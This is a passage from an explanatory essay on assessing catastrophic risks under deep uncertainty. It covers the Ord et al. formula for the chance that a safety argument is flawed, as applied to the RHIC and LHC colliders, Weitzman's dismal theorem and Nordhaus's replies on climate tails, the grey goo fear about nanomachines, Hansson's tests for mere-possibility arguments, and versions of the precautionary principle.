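His other objections still apply. On sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports a factor of only 10, which gives a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. Even 10⁻¹² is 1,000 times higher than the limit he derived from radiation policy.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

According to Ord and colleagues, RHIC had been running for five years before anyone published this correction. They used the case to support their warning that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The chance of a mistake in the argument may be much larger than the estimated risk.

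Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound. P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true. The catastrophe can happen in two ways. The argument may be sound and the unlikely event happens anyway, which has probability P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*). Or the argument may be unsound and the event happens, which has probability P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*). Exactly one of *A* and not *A* is true, so the two can be added:

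P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total is:

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

A reasonable estimate of the risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. When scientists call a disaster impossible, as Batzel did for igniting the atmosphere, the first term becomes zero but the second doesn't change.

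The guess that 1 in 1,000 arguments fail can be compared with retraction rates. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all got the scrutiny that the leading journals receive. A paper can also be wrong without anyone retracting it. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but long arguments give more room for error. The supernova argument for RHIC takes about 30 steps, and if each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one is about 0.3%.

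They divide possible mistakes into three kinds:

- In a theory error, the science itself is inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from its heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity warms it.
- In a model error, the science is sound but someone has left out something important when applying it. Ord and colleagues give Castle Bravo as an example, though Bates and Chadwick dispute the usual explanation.
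- In a calculation error, the sums are wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

The published version of Kent's article doubled the most conservative Brookhaven bound by mistake, a small error that he corrected in 2015.

The argument is sound only if the theory (*T*), the model (*M*) and the calculation (*C*) are all good enough, so P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M*|*T*) × P(*C*). Someone who is 99.9% sure of each should be about 99.7% sure that the argument is sound.

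Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, the risk of disaster had to be below 1,000 divided by the world's population of about 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They supposed that the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, which meant that the chance of disaster if it was flawed had to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for confidence that the chance was that low, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the last word.

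The total risk depends heavily on that last probability, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and nobody has data on it. A flaw removes a reason to think the collider is safe, but it isn't evidence of danger, so the estimated risk returns to what it was before the argument was made. Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, found a real flaw in the safety case for RHIC but still thought the risk was tiny. Someone who puts the chance of disaster without the safety argument at one in a million gets a total risk of 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.65 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues would ask what justifies the one in a million, and the answer has to come from the physics of strangelets and black holes, not from the formula.

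### Does the formula prove too much?

For moderate probabilities, extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk as raise it, as some critics say. But if a report mistakenly puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any figure that might be correct instead is higher.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, because any proof might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues reply that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. The section on self-replicating nanomachines examines this argument. A collider is different because physicists can describe how running it might cause a disaster, and they know of no comparable way for an idle collider to cause one. The reply therefore limits the formula to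 dangers with some known mechanism, and the size of the risk still depends on how plausible that mechanism is.

The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that people should take a report's figure at face value. In their example, the risk is then:

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is still 100 times higher than the report's figure. A reader who accepts the method's result of one in a million should therefore change their estimate a great deal, even if they strongly doubt the method.

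### Arguments in layers

Every argument has some chance of failing, but a second argument can cover the cases in which the first fails. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) for taking this approach. The paper gives a three-layered argument that the LHC will not produce dangerous black holes.

1. The black holes should evaporate. Stephen Hawking's theory predicts it, and several other derivations give the same result. There is also a more general reason. In quantum physics, a heavy object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law protects a black hole that came from ordinary particles. It should last around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But nobody has directly observed Hawking's radiation.

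2. If they do not evaporate, most should carry an electric charge, because they come from charged quarks. Electric forces would stop even a fast charged black hole inside the Earth or the Sun. Cosmic rays would have left billions of them there by now, with no visible effect. To escape this argument, a black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, and both processes follow from similar quantum principles.

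3. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, the question is how fast they grow. The extra dimensions strengthen gravity only below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to grow significantly inside the Earth. If it is greater, growth could be faster. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop fast black holes, and those from cosmic rays would have destroyed them. Some of these stars are more than a billion years old, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres.

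The two ranges in the third layer overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. The evidence from white dwarfs avoids most of the selection effect because we can see these stars from a safe distance.

The three layers are not fully independent, since a discovery that overturned Hawking's theory might well undermine the second layer too. If they were independent and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a billion cases. Suppose instead that the first has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the second then fails half the time, and the third then fails 1 time in 100. The chance that all three fail is then 5 in a million. With that figure in Ord and colleagues' calculation for the LHC, the risk would stay within their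 limit as long as the chance of disaster after such a failure was below 3%, instead of 0.15%.

The third layer adds the most because it relies on different science. To swallow a planet, a black hole has to draw in matter from far beyond its own edge. Physicists have tested gravity and the flow of matter at those distances, so they do not need to know what happens inside the black hole.

The arguments were more independent of one another than the people making them were. Michelangelo Mangano, who works at CERN, helped write CERN's 2008 safety review, and its section on black holes relies on his paper with Steven Giddings. Kent had recommended involving experts with no stake in the experiment and agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance. Ord and colleagues suggest having other teams repeat the calculations and a group of devil's advocates try to show that the danger is real.

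### What the LHC's operation adds

The LHC produced its first collisions in November 2009 and has not destroyed the Earth. Like the 1,000 failure-free runs of the machine in the first section, this is strong evidence against a prediction of almost certain disaster, but it hardly helps to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from no risk.

As with vacuum decay, survivors would also see no past disaster, whatever the risk had been. A slow disaster could already have begun, since a black hole or strangelet might take a long time to grow.

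Measurements from colliders are more useful. Ellis and colleagues report that the particles produced at RHIC fit a simple model based on temperature and on the density of protons and neutrons. Under this model, the LHC should make strangelets less often than RHIC, if either can make them. This supports the theoretical arguments the Brookhaven committee relied on. Experiments at the LHC have also looked for microscopic black holes and reported none. A search for the burst of particles from an evaporating black hole would miss a stable one, but it does test the theories in which the LHC could make black holes.

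Physicists' failure to find an evaporating black hole or a positively charged strangelet is also less exposed to the selection effect. They would have survived finding one, so the failure is evidence about the physics and not only about their luck.

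## Climate change and the worst outcomes that data cannot exclude

Physicists could answer fears about colliders by pointing to cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions all the time, but there is no comparable record for greenhouse gases. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that carbon dioxide stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years, and never rose by more than 25 parts per million within a thousand years. By 2009 it had reached 385 parts per million, and the latest rise of 25 parts per million had taken ten years.

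Economists usually assess climate policy with cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of cutting emissions with the expected damage the cuts prevent. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) recalls that most early studies recommended modest cuts at first and tighter ones later. Economists argued mainly about the discount rate, which determines how much weight future damage gets. Martin Weitzman thought the small chance of extreme warming could matter more. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem, which states that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from the worst outcomes is infinite, however much data people collect.

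### How doubt about the spread fattens the tail

A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks exponentially or faster as they get worse, and a fat tail if it shrinks more slowly. The bell curve has a thin tail, but people can rely on that only if they know its standard deviation.

Suppose that future warming follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C. The chance of exceeding the average by more than 6°C is about 0.13%. Now suppose that the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1°C or 3°C. Averaging the chances in the two cases gives about 1.1%, which is about eight times higher. For warming more than 12°C above the average, this uncertainty about the standard deviation makes the chance about 16,000 times higher.

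The tail in this example is still thin in the end, because the standard deviation cannot be more than 3°C. Weitzman set no upper limit. In his model, people estimate the standard deviation *s* from *n* past observations. Before they see any data, they give each value of *s* a probability proportional to 1/*s*ᵏ, where *k* stands for the strength of their prior knowledge. After they have seen the data, the probability of a very large *s* still shrinks only as 1/*s*ⁿ⁺ᵏ. Averaging the bell curves over every possible *s* gives a distribution called Student's *t*:

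*f*(*y*) ∝ [1 + (*y* − *μ*)²/(*nv*)]^(−(*n* + *k*)/2)

Here *y* is the outcome, *μ* is its average and *v* is the variance of the observations. Far from the average, the probability shrinks as a power of the distance, more slowly than an exponential would. More data raises *n* and makes the tail thinner, but it remains fat for any finite *n*. Weitzman showed that much the same happens if the original distribution is not a bell curve. The tail is fat because observations come mostly from the middle of a distribution and so provide little evidence about how often extreme events occur.

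### From a fat tail to an infinite loss

Whether the expected loss is infinite also depends on how much people value consumption when they have very little. Let *C* be future consumption as a share of today's, after subtracting the damage from climate change. Weitzman used a standard utility function:

*U* = *C*^(1 − *η*)/(1 − *η*)

The number *η* measures aversion to risk, and economists often set it at about 2. Marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption, is *C*^(−*η*), where *C* is consumption as a multiple of today's. If *η* is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of today's consumption as to someone today, and a million times as much to someone with a thousandth. Leaving discounting aside, the average marginal utility over all future outcomes is how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future.

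If the logarithm of *C* follows a bell curve with average *μ* and a known standard deviation *s*, expected marginal utility is:

*E* = exp(−*ημ* + ½*η*²*s*²)

With *η* = 2 and *μ* = 0, *E* is 7.4 when *s* is 1, about 3,000 when *s* is 2, and 66 million when *s* is 3. Someone who doesn't know *s* has to average *E* over all possible values of *s*. If *n* + *k* is 20, a large value of *s* is about a million times more likely than one twice as large, but doubling *s* from 3 to 6 multiplies *E* by nearly 3 × 10²³. For any finite *n* + *k*, *E* eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks as *s* increases, so the average is infinite.

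### Where to stop counting

In practice, an economist has to set a limit on how bad an outcome to consider. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, gives an example that makes the effect of this limit easy to calculate. He compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century, both with about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more. The chance of 10°C or more is 0.7% in the thin-tailed distribution and 4% in the fat-tailed one. He assumes that warming of *T* degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + *T*) of its original level, so 9°C leaves a tenth.

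Pindyck argues that marginal utility should have an upper limit, because zero consumption usually means death, which is extremely bad but not infinitely bad. The table shows results from his formulas with *η* = 2 and marginal utility held constant below a given level of consumption.

| Consumption left at the cut-off | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
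| 20% | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| 0.01% | 13.0 | 1,390 |
| No cut-off | 13 | infinite |

Lowering the cut-off below 10% hardly changes the result with the thin tail, but with the fat tail the result keeps growing. In the first two rows, the thin tail gives the higher value because it has more probability at 2 or 3°C. Pindyck concludes that a fat tail does not always justify spending more. On his formula, consumption would fall as far as in the lower rows only with at least 99°C of warming, which is absurd, but on a harsher formula it could fall that far at lower temperatures.

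Weitzman's own cut-off is a level of consumption *D* below which civilisation ends. He derives it from *λ*, which measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of that. When *η* is 2, *D* = 1/(1 + *λ*). Studies of what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death suggest a *λ* of around 100 for one human life, so *D* would be about 1% of today's consumption. For the end of civilisation *λ* should be higher, but nobody knows how much higher.

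On this model, people should give up a share *pλ*/(1 + *pλ*) of their consumption to remove a probability *p* of the end of civilisation. In Weitzman's example, the risk is 0.5% and *λ* is 1,000, so the share is 83%.

| *λ* | Share to give up if the risk is 0.5% | Share to give up if the risk is 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 33% |

### Estimates of climate sensitivity

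Weitzman needed rough probabilities for extreme warming to apply the theorem. He started with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, judged that it was likely between 2 and 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, but could not exclude much higher values. The IPCC cited 22 studies, and Weitzman averaged their upper limits to get a 5% chance of more than 7°C and about a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

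Weitzman then allowed for the carbon dioxide and methane that warming releases, for instance from thawing permafrost. Without any feedback, a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2°C of warming. With feedback of strength *g*, it causes 1.2/(1 − *g*). A sensitivity of 3°C corresponds to *g* = 0.6, and one study suggested that the extra gases add 0.067 to *g*. This raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C, because 1 − *g* is already close to zero at the higher sensitivities. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

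Nordhaus objected to averaging the 22 studies. If they contain independent evidence, combining them should produce a narrower distribution than that of a typical study. In his example, one group has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Averaging the two groups' upper limits for the mean gives about 0.36, while pooling the data gives an upper limit of about 0.02. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that most climate scientists would regard the studies as different models rather than repeated samples from one. He added that even a 2% chance of more than 6.4°C would disturb him.

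In The Globalist's *Climate Change* (2015), Gernot Wagner and Weitzman wrote that the estimated range of climate sensitivity was no more precise than it had been three decades earlier. They put the chance of eventual warming of 6°C or more at slightly above 10%, a figure that also depends on future emissions. The IPCC's next assessment, in 2021, narrowed the sensitivity range, giving 2.5 to 4°C as likely and 2 to 5°C as very likely (a probability of at least 90%). If the remaining 10% is split evenly between the two ends, there is about a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C. Weitzman's threshold for the same probability was 7°C. Adding his allowance for released gases raises the 5°C to 6.9°C, compared with his 11.5°C.

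The theorem still applies to the narrower range, since it holds for any finite amount of evidence. But anyone who uses a finite cut-off should now expect a smaller loss from the tail.

### Is the tail fat enough?

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, first replied to Weitzman in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). One of his main objections is to how Weitzman's utility function treats consumption near zero. If a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, the function implies that society should pay even if the probability of impact were 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus noted that the United States was spending only about $4 million a year on tracking asteroids. This spending shows how governments behave, but it may be too low.

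Nordhaus also argued that a fat tail alone does not make expected marginal utility infinite. If the chance of consumption falling below a small fraction *c* shrinks in proportion to *c*ᵃ, expected marginal utility is finite as long as *η* is less than *a*. (Nordhaus gives the limit as *a* + 1, which doesn't match the cumulative curve he fitted.) In Pindyck's fat-tailed example, *a* is 4/3 and *η* is 2, so expected marginal utility is infinite.

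To estimate *a*, Nordhaus collected falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of the worst falls came from wars and swings in commodity prices. He estimated *a* at about 4.2 for falls of more than 15%, and at about 2.4, give or take 0.75, for falls of more than 70%. With *η* at 2, expected marginal utility is finite in both cases, but only narrowly in the second. National collapses may also be a poor guide to a global one, because a ruined country can still get food and aid from its neighbours.

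Weitzman's model has a much fatter tail than these because it applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption, so he gets an infinite result for any positive *η*. Nordhaus saw little reason to accept that model. Most knowledge of climate sensitivity comes from physics, which might rule out very high values in advance. He also used 400,000 years of data from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica. Temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation exaggerates how strongly the gas warms the planet. It therefore gives an upper bound on sensitivity, which he put at about 12°C.

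Weitzman answered that a limit on temperature would not limit the harm. Economists measure damage at 2 or 3°C and extrapolate, but very different formulas fit the damage at low temperatures equally well. He compared 1/(1 + *γT*²), the usual formula for the share of consumption that remains, with exp(−*γT*²). If both give a 2% loss at 2.5°C, they give losses of 32% and 37% at 12°C, and 57% and 73% at 20°C. These two formulas differ most above Nordhaus's limit. But Pindyck's formula gives a loss of 92% at 12°C, and nobody has observations at that temperature to show which of the three is closest.

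Capping marginal utility, as Pindyck proposed, doesn't fully solve the problem for Weitzman either, because it replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the cap (see the fat-tailed column in the first table).

### Other hazards and the chance to change course

If the theorem justified unlimited spending on climate change, it might also justify unlimited spending on other dangers. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* lists some that Nordhaus named, including strangelets, runaway computer systems and rogue weeds. Nordhaus warned that people who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety".

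Weitzman called this guilt by association. He said each serious hazard might deserve its own analysis, but that was no reason to ignore the tail for climate change. He also thought climate change was more worrying than most of the others. Natural selection has already acted on countless genetic combinations, so engineered crops are unlikely to overrun wild species. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits, and an impact so large that it occurs only once in 100 million years has a chance of about 2 in a million over two centuries. His 1% chance of 20°C of warming is 5,000 times as large, though he gives the ratio as roughly 10,000.

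Such comparisons make sense only with a finite cut-off. If two risks both have infinite expected losses, the more likely one is no worse than the other, as with the rival gods in Pascal's wager. The precautions may have fat tails too. Weitzman mentions nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight).

Nordhaus's other reply was that societies can learn and correct course, so people could cut emissions faster if they found that climate sensitivity was very high. The abstract of a paper co-written by Gerard Roe, posted on Stand-Up Economist, emphasizes timing. The oceans heat up so slowly that the extreme temperatures caused by high sensitivity would arrive late, which leaves more time to find out how high it is.

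The same slowness makes mistakes hard to reverse. Weitzman gives rough estimates of how much of any added carbon dioxide stays in the air:

| Time after emission | Share still in the air |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% |
| 100 years | 35% |
| 1,000 years | 20% |
| 10,000 years | 10% |
| 100,000 years | 5% |

In 2009 he knew of no technology that could quickly remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. Reflecting sunlight might cool the planet in an emergency, but with unknown side effects. He accepted that nobody had yet shown whether people could learn fast enough to correct course in time, and he called relying on a later correction an article of faith. The history of climate sensitivity estimates suggests that learning is possible but slow, since the IPCC did not narrow its range until 2021.

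### Pascal's wager or a limit of cost-benefit analysis

Wagner and Weitzman acknowledged that some people call this reasoning a variant of Pascal's wager. They preferred the name "Dismal Dilemma".

The infinite version works like Pascal's wager when it is used to decide how much to spend. Weitzman asked what policymakers should do if they think his fat-tailed model and a critic's thin-tailed model are equally likely to be right. He answered that policy should lean towards the fat-tailed model, because wrongly relying on the thin-tailed one would be much worse than the opposite mistake. That is sensible when the losses are finite. But if one of them is infinite, the expected loss is infinite however small the probability, so evidence about the climate no longer matters.

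With a finite *λ*, evidence matters again. At *λ* = 1,000, reducing the risk from 0.5% to 0.005% lowers the justified sacrifice from 83% of consumption to 4.8%. But someone could then bring it back up to 33% by raising *λ* to 10,000, much as the mugger raises his offer when Pascal lowers the probability. Surveys and market prices provide some evidence about the value of one life, but very little about the value of civilisation.

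Nordhaus pointed out that the theorem also leaves out policy, so it gives no value for *d*, the reduction in probability that a precaution achieves. If no mission could stop the very largest asteroids, they would not affect how much to spend on missions. Cutting emissions reduces the chance of extreme warming, so this point matters less for climate change, but an economist still has to estimate the size of that reduction.

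The theorem is more convincing as a warning about method. Nordhaus illustrates the warning with building codes. Planners who consider only earthquakes that occur at least once a century might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They can then repeat the analysis with earthquakes that occur once in a thousand years, then once in ten thousand. They have an answer if the safe distance approaches a limit as they include rarer earthquakes. But if it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the method cannot identify a best policy, and the result depends on the rarest earthquake they include.

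Weitzman similarly asked climate economists to include outcomes in which people lose 99% or more of their consumption, to try several damage formulas, and to tell policymakers when the results disagree. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to these ideas than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus agreed that analysts should take extreme outcomes seriously, but concluded that nobody had yet shown climate change to be a case in which the answer never settles.

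Neither of them thought that society should give up nearly all its consumption. When Wagner and Weitzman had to name a price for carbon dioxide in 2015, they said at least $40 a ton, the US government's figure from conventional cost-benefit models. They were fairly sure it was too low but had no better number.

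## Self-replicating nanomachines and arguments from mere possibility

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler warned that self-replicating nanomachines might consume all life on Earth. Nobody has ever built such machines, and scientists have disagreed about whether anyone could. The fear therefore rested on little more than a possibility, whereas economists who worried about extreme warming could at least measure the carbon dioxide in the air.

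### The grey goo scare

Nanotechnology is engineering on the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Drexler proposed microscopic "assemblers" that would build objects one molecule at a time. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. If every assembler copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, after ten hours and 36 doublings. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw materials first.

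Bacteria can double almost as fast as the artificial replicators Drexler imagined, but they soon run out of food or meet competitors. Drexler feared that artificial replicators would be tougher and able to feed on more kinds of material, and would turn the biosphere to dust within days. People called this outcome "grey goo".

Microscopic machinery can copy itself, as bacteria do, but it is uncertain whether engineers could build a version that outcompetes living things in the wild. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* compares the feared machines to synthetic life forms, made by researchers who have better materials than a cell does. The science journalist Roger Highfield called it "entirely potty" to think that humans could shuffle nature's building blocks more than nature already has. But evolution has produced only designs that could arise through small changes to earlier organisms.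 It may never have produced anything like an assembler, whereas cosmic rays had already caused collisions like those in particle colliders many times over.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work in nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics because he doubted that any defence would be safe. In Britain, remarks by the Prince of Wales in 2003 led to headlines about grey goo, as a member of the country's official nanotechnology working group recalled in *Physics World*.

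The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had set up that group. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants in its workshop thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The chemist Richard Smalley had argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too thick to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of an atom. Drexler answered that enzymes build molecules without fingers. Some experts at the workshop worried more about nanotubes and other tiny particles that already existed and might harm health. The group's full report, in July 2004, likewise treated self-replicating machines as too remote to concern regulators and concentrated on particles.

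Drexler revised his own warning in 2004, in a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Drexler (2004) summarized their argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that manufacturing with molecular precision is simpler and more efficient without self-replicating systems. The machines in a factory might together make the parts for a second factory, though none of them could survive outside. A replicator that ate the biosphere would also have to move about, find its own materials and energy, and carry its own instructions. A manufacturer has no reason to build in these abilities. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that runaway replicators would arise only if someone built them on purpose. Drexler still thought that the laws of physics allowed them.

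Drexler wanted nanotechnology to go ahead and complained that talk of grey goo had hampered rational debate, so he had a motive to reassure people. But readers can check his argument about design. It greatly lowers the probability we should assign to an accident and hardly changes the probability of deliberate misuse.

Forty years after the book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that could work outside a laboratory. Chemists have made molecular motors, and drug companies use fatty particles about 100 nanometres across to deliver the RNA in some Covid-19 vaccines. In 2011 researchers at New York University made small patterns of DNA that could be copied from one generation to the next, but the researchers had to supply the pieces and warm the mixture to separate the copies.

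This outcome does not refute the original warning, which was about what would happen if someone built a replicator. The LHC's safety record is based on actual collisions, but nobody has ever switched on a free-living replicator, so the absence of a disaster is no evidence that one would be safe. The outcome does count against predictions that assemblers would exist by now, but it doesn't show whether they are impossible or whether few people have seriously tried to make them.

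### Why anyone can make such an argument about anything

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, thinks that risk analysis has little to offer on questions like this, because nobody can give the probabilities a meaningful value. He looks instead at the structure of what people say. In his terms, a mere possibility argument draws a conclusion from the bare fact that an action could have a certain result. It has two forms:

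- Negative: *A* can lead to *B*. *B* should not happen. Therefore *A* should not happen.
- Positive: *A* can lead to *B*. *B* should happen. Therefore *A* should happen.

If *A* is nanotechnology, *B* could be mind control in the negative form of the argument and a device that clears blocked arteries in the positive form. Hansson notes that enthusiasts and critics each readily see how uncertain the other side's predictions are but play down the uncertainty of their own.

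Some arguments from mere possibility are good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head for fun and is about to pull the trigger when someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should still put it down, since he gives up nothing of value by doing so. Hansson contrasts this with a demand to stop research on tiny drug carriers because they might prove toxic after years of use. This argument is much less persuasive, because the carriers might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

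Anyone can produce an unlimited number of mere possibility arguments. Actions have unpredictable effects, so almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to nuclear war, as Hansson observes, but so might a decision not to build it. If people respond only to the possibilities someone happens to mention, they will act on an arbitrary sample, and whoever chooses which ones to mention can support whatever they already believed.

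### Two tests for a possibility

Hansson proposes two tests to separate the possibilities that deserve attention from the rest.

The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result of the same action that is just as plausible and at least as important. Hansson's example is an insect-sized robot, which might carry out attacks but might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. A critic can reply that terrorists might use the robot, and a supporter can reply that it would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson leaves the dispute open because the test is meant to make people examine their assumptions.

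Whether the grey goo argument succeeds depends on what *A* is. If *A* is nanotechnology as a whole, its benefits might include cheap solar power and cures for cancer. Most people would think these matter less than the survival of life on Earth, so they do not defeat the warning. But nanotechnology might also stop a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. If nobody can show that this is less plausible than grey goo, the mere possibility of grey goo is no longer a reason to stop nanotechnology as a whole. Hansson notes that when the two outcomes are equally urgent, the possibility of stopping a plague only cancels the objection and does not show that anyone should develop the technology.

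Now let *A* be building a replicator that can live off the biosphere. If Phoenix and Drexler are right that manufacturers have no use for one, it is hard to name a comparable benefit, and the warning still holds.

The test of alternative causes is whether an equally serious harm could just as plausibly come about without *A*. Hansson applies it to the fear of a "nano divide" between people who have the technology and people who do not. Any useful new technology could create such a divide, including any that is funded instead of nanotechnology. The test also applies to hopes, such as the hope that nanotechnology will make desalination cheap. Unless there is a credible design for this, biotechnology might be just as likely to do it.

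Only nanomachines could cause grey goo in the strict sense, so the narrow warning also passes this test. The vaguer claim that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity does worse, because engineered microbes might also do that. A ban might even leave the work to careless laboratories if only careful ones obeyed it.

The reply about the dropped pencil, in the debate about colliders, is an application of this test.

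Both tests rely on judging that one possibility is "not less plausible" than another. Hansson counts two possibilities as equally plausible when nobody can tell which is more plausible, and he denies that this implicitly introduces probabilities. But people will disagree about when they can tell. Drexler described grey goo in detail, and a detailed story can seem more plausible than a vague hope of stopping a plague, even if the evidence for it is no stronger.

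In 2011 Hansson built the tests into a procedure with five steps:

1. Search for possibilities that point in different directions. For nanomachines, this means collecting medical and military uses along with grey goo.
2. Ask scientists to refute the possibilities or make them more specific, as Smalley and Drexler tried to do.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. They deserve more attention if they involve something new, if their effects have no limit in space or time, or if they disturb a complex system such as an ecosystem.
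5. Imagine looking back on the decision from each way that things might turn out, and look for a course of action that would still be defensible. Hansson calls this hypothetical retrospection.

A free-living replicator meets all three criteria in step 4. So does a case from Hansson's earlier work, a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one. He thinks it would be reasonable to refuse to release the altered earthworm even after its makers had answered every specific worry.

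Step 2 can conflict with precaution. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the water on Earth into polywater and end life. Researchers soon found that polywater did not exist. If they had heeded the warning, they would not have done the experiments that proved it groundless. Giving up a whole field, as Joy wanted for the most dangerous research, would also prevent experiments that could show a warning to be groundless.

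### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties already include the precautionary principle, a rule for acting on uncertain threats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further, calling for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established the causes, and putting the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

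The Rio version of the precautionary principle does little more than rule out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) points out that someone who takes no precautions still complies with it, as long as they do not blame scientific uncertainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions demand too much. If any possible risk requires regulation, and regulation has risks too, the principle forbids every option. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of doing nothing are seldom equal.

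The philosopher Neil Manson made a more precise objection in 2002. He argued that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a kind of damage, a standard of evidence and a remedy. Combining catastrophic damage with the weakest possible standard of evidence gives what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires people to adopt the remedy if, for all anyone knows, an activity might cause a catastrophe. Manson argued that this repeats Pascal's wager and is open to a version of the many-gods objection, because for all anyone knows, the remedy might cause a catastrophe too. For example, a ban on nanotechnology might leave people without their only defence against a catastrophe.

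Raising the standard of evidence avoids this objection, but it can make the principle too narrow. Turner and Hartzell ask how much evidence of a threat the principle should require. Manson's objection returns if very little is enough, while requiring a great deal excludes the uncertain cases that the principle was meant to cover. Turner and Hartzell also distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm and repairing it afterwards. Nobody could repair a biosphere that replicators had consumed, and it is hard to choose among the other measures without knowing how the machine would work.

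### When worst-case reasoning is sound

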